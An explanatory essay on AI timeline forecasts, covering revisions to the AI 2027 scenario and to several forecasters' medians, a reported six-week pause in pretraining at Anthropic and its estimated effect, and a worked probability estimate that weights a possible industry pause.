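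*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario predicted both test scores and AI's contribution to research, so progress can be behind schedule on the first and ahead on the second. But this mismatch is a reason to doubt that either measure alone shows how close the scenario is to coming true.

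Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was at first too optimistic about AI progress and then too pessimistic. He had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. When they fell well short, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a trend-breaking breakthrough. According to Mowshowitz, he later expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

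The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. Part of that change came from new data and part from Kokotajlo's judgement that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. Reaching the shorter horizon takes 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months less at his estimate of four months per doubling.

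In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. Their forecast had barely changed since the spring, and the large revision came less than three months later. Cotra's biological-anchors forecast had also moved by ten years within two years. Forecasts that change this much are still useful for showing which evidence matters, but a median that shifts by a year or more within months should have wide error bars.

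### How deliberate slowdowns change the dates

Nearly all of these forecasts assume that companies will build more capable AI as soon as they can. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and make the model more reliably aligned with human aims. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

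At METR's rate, Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause is about 0.4 of a doubling. If the pause delayed every part of AI development equally, the time horizon would be about 23% shorter on any given date. The real effect is probably much smaller, because Anthropic continues its smaller experiments and its competitors haven't stopped. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) models the pause as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other measures may matter more. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that it is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

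A longer slowdown would need more companies, and probably more countries, to take part. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an international agreement, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Forecasters can include a possible pause by weighting the outcomes with and without one. Suppose someone gives a superhuman AI researcher a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if the whole industry pauses for a year. If that person thinks there is a 20% chance of such a pause, the overall probability is

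0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 46%

Someone could therefore call the milestone likely in 2027 if there is no slowdown, as Lifland and colleagues do, and still think it probably won't arrive that year.
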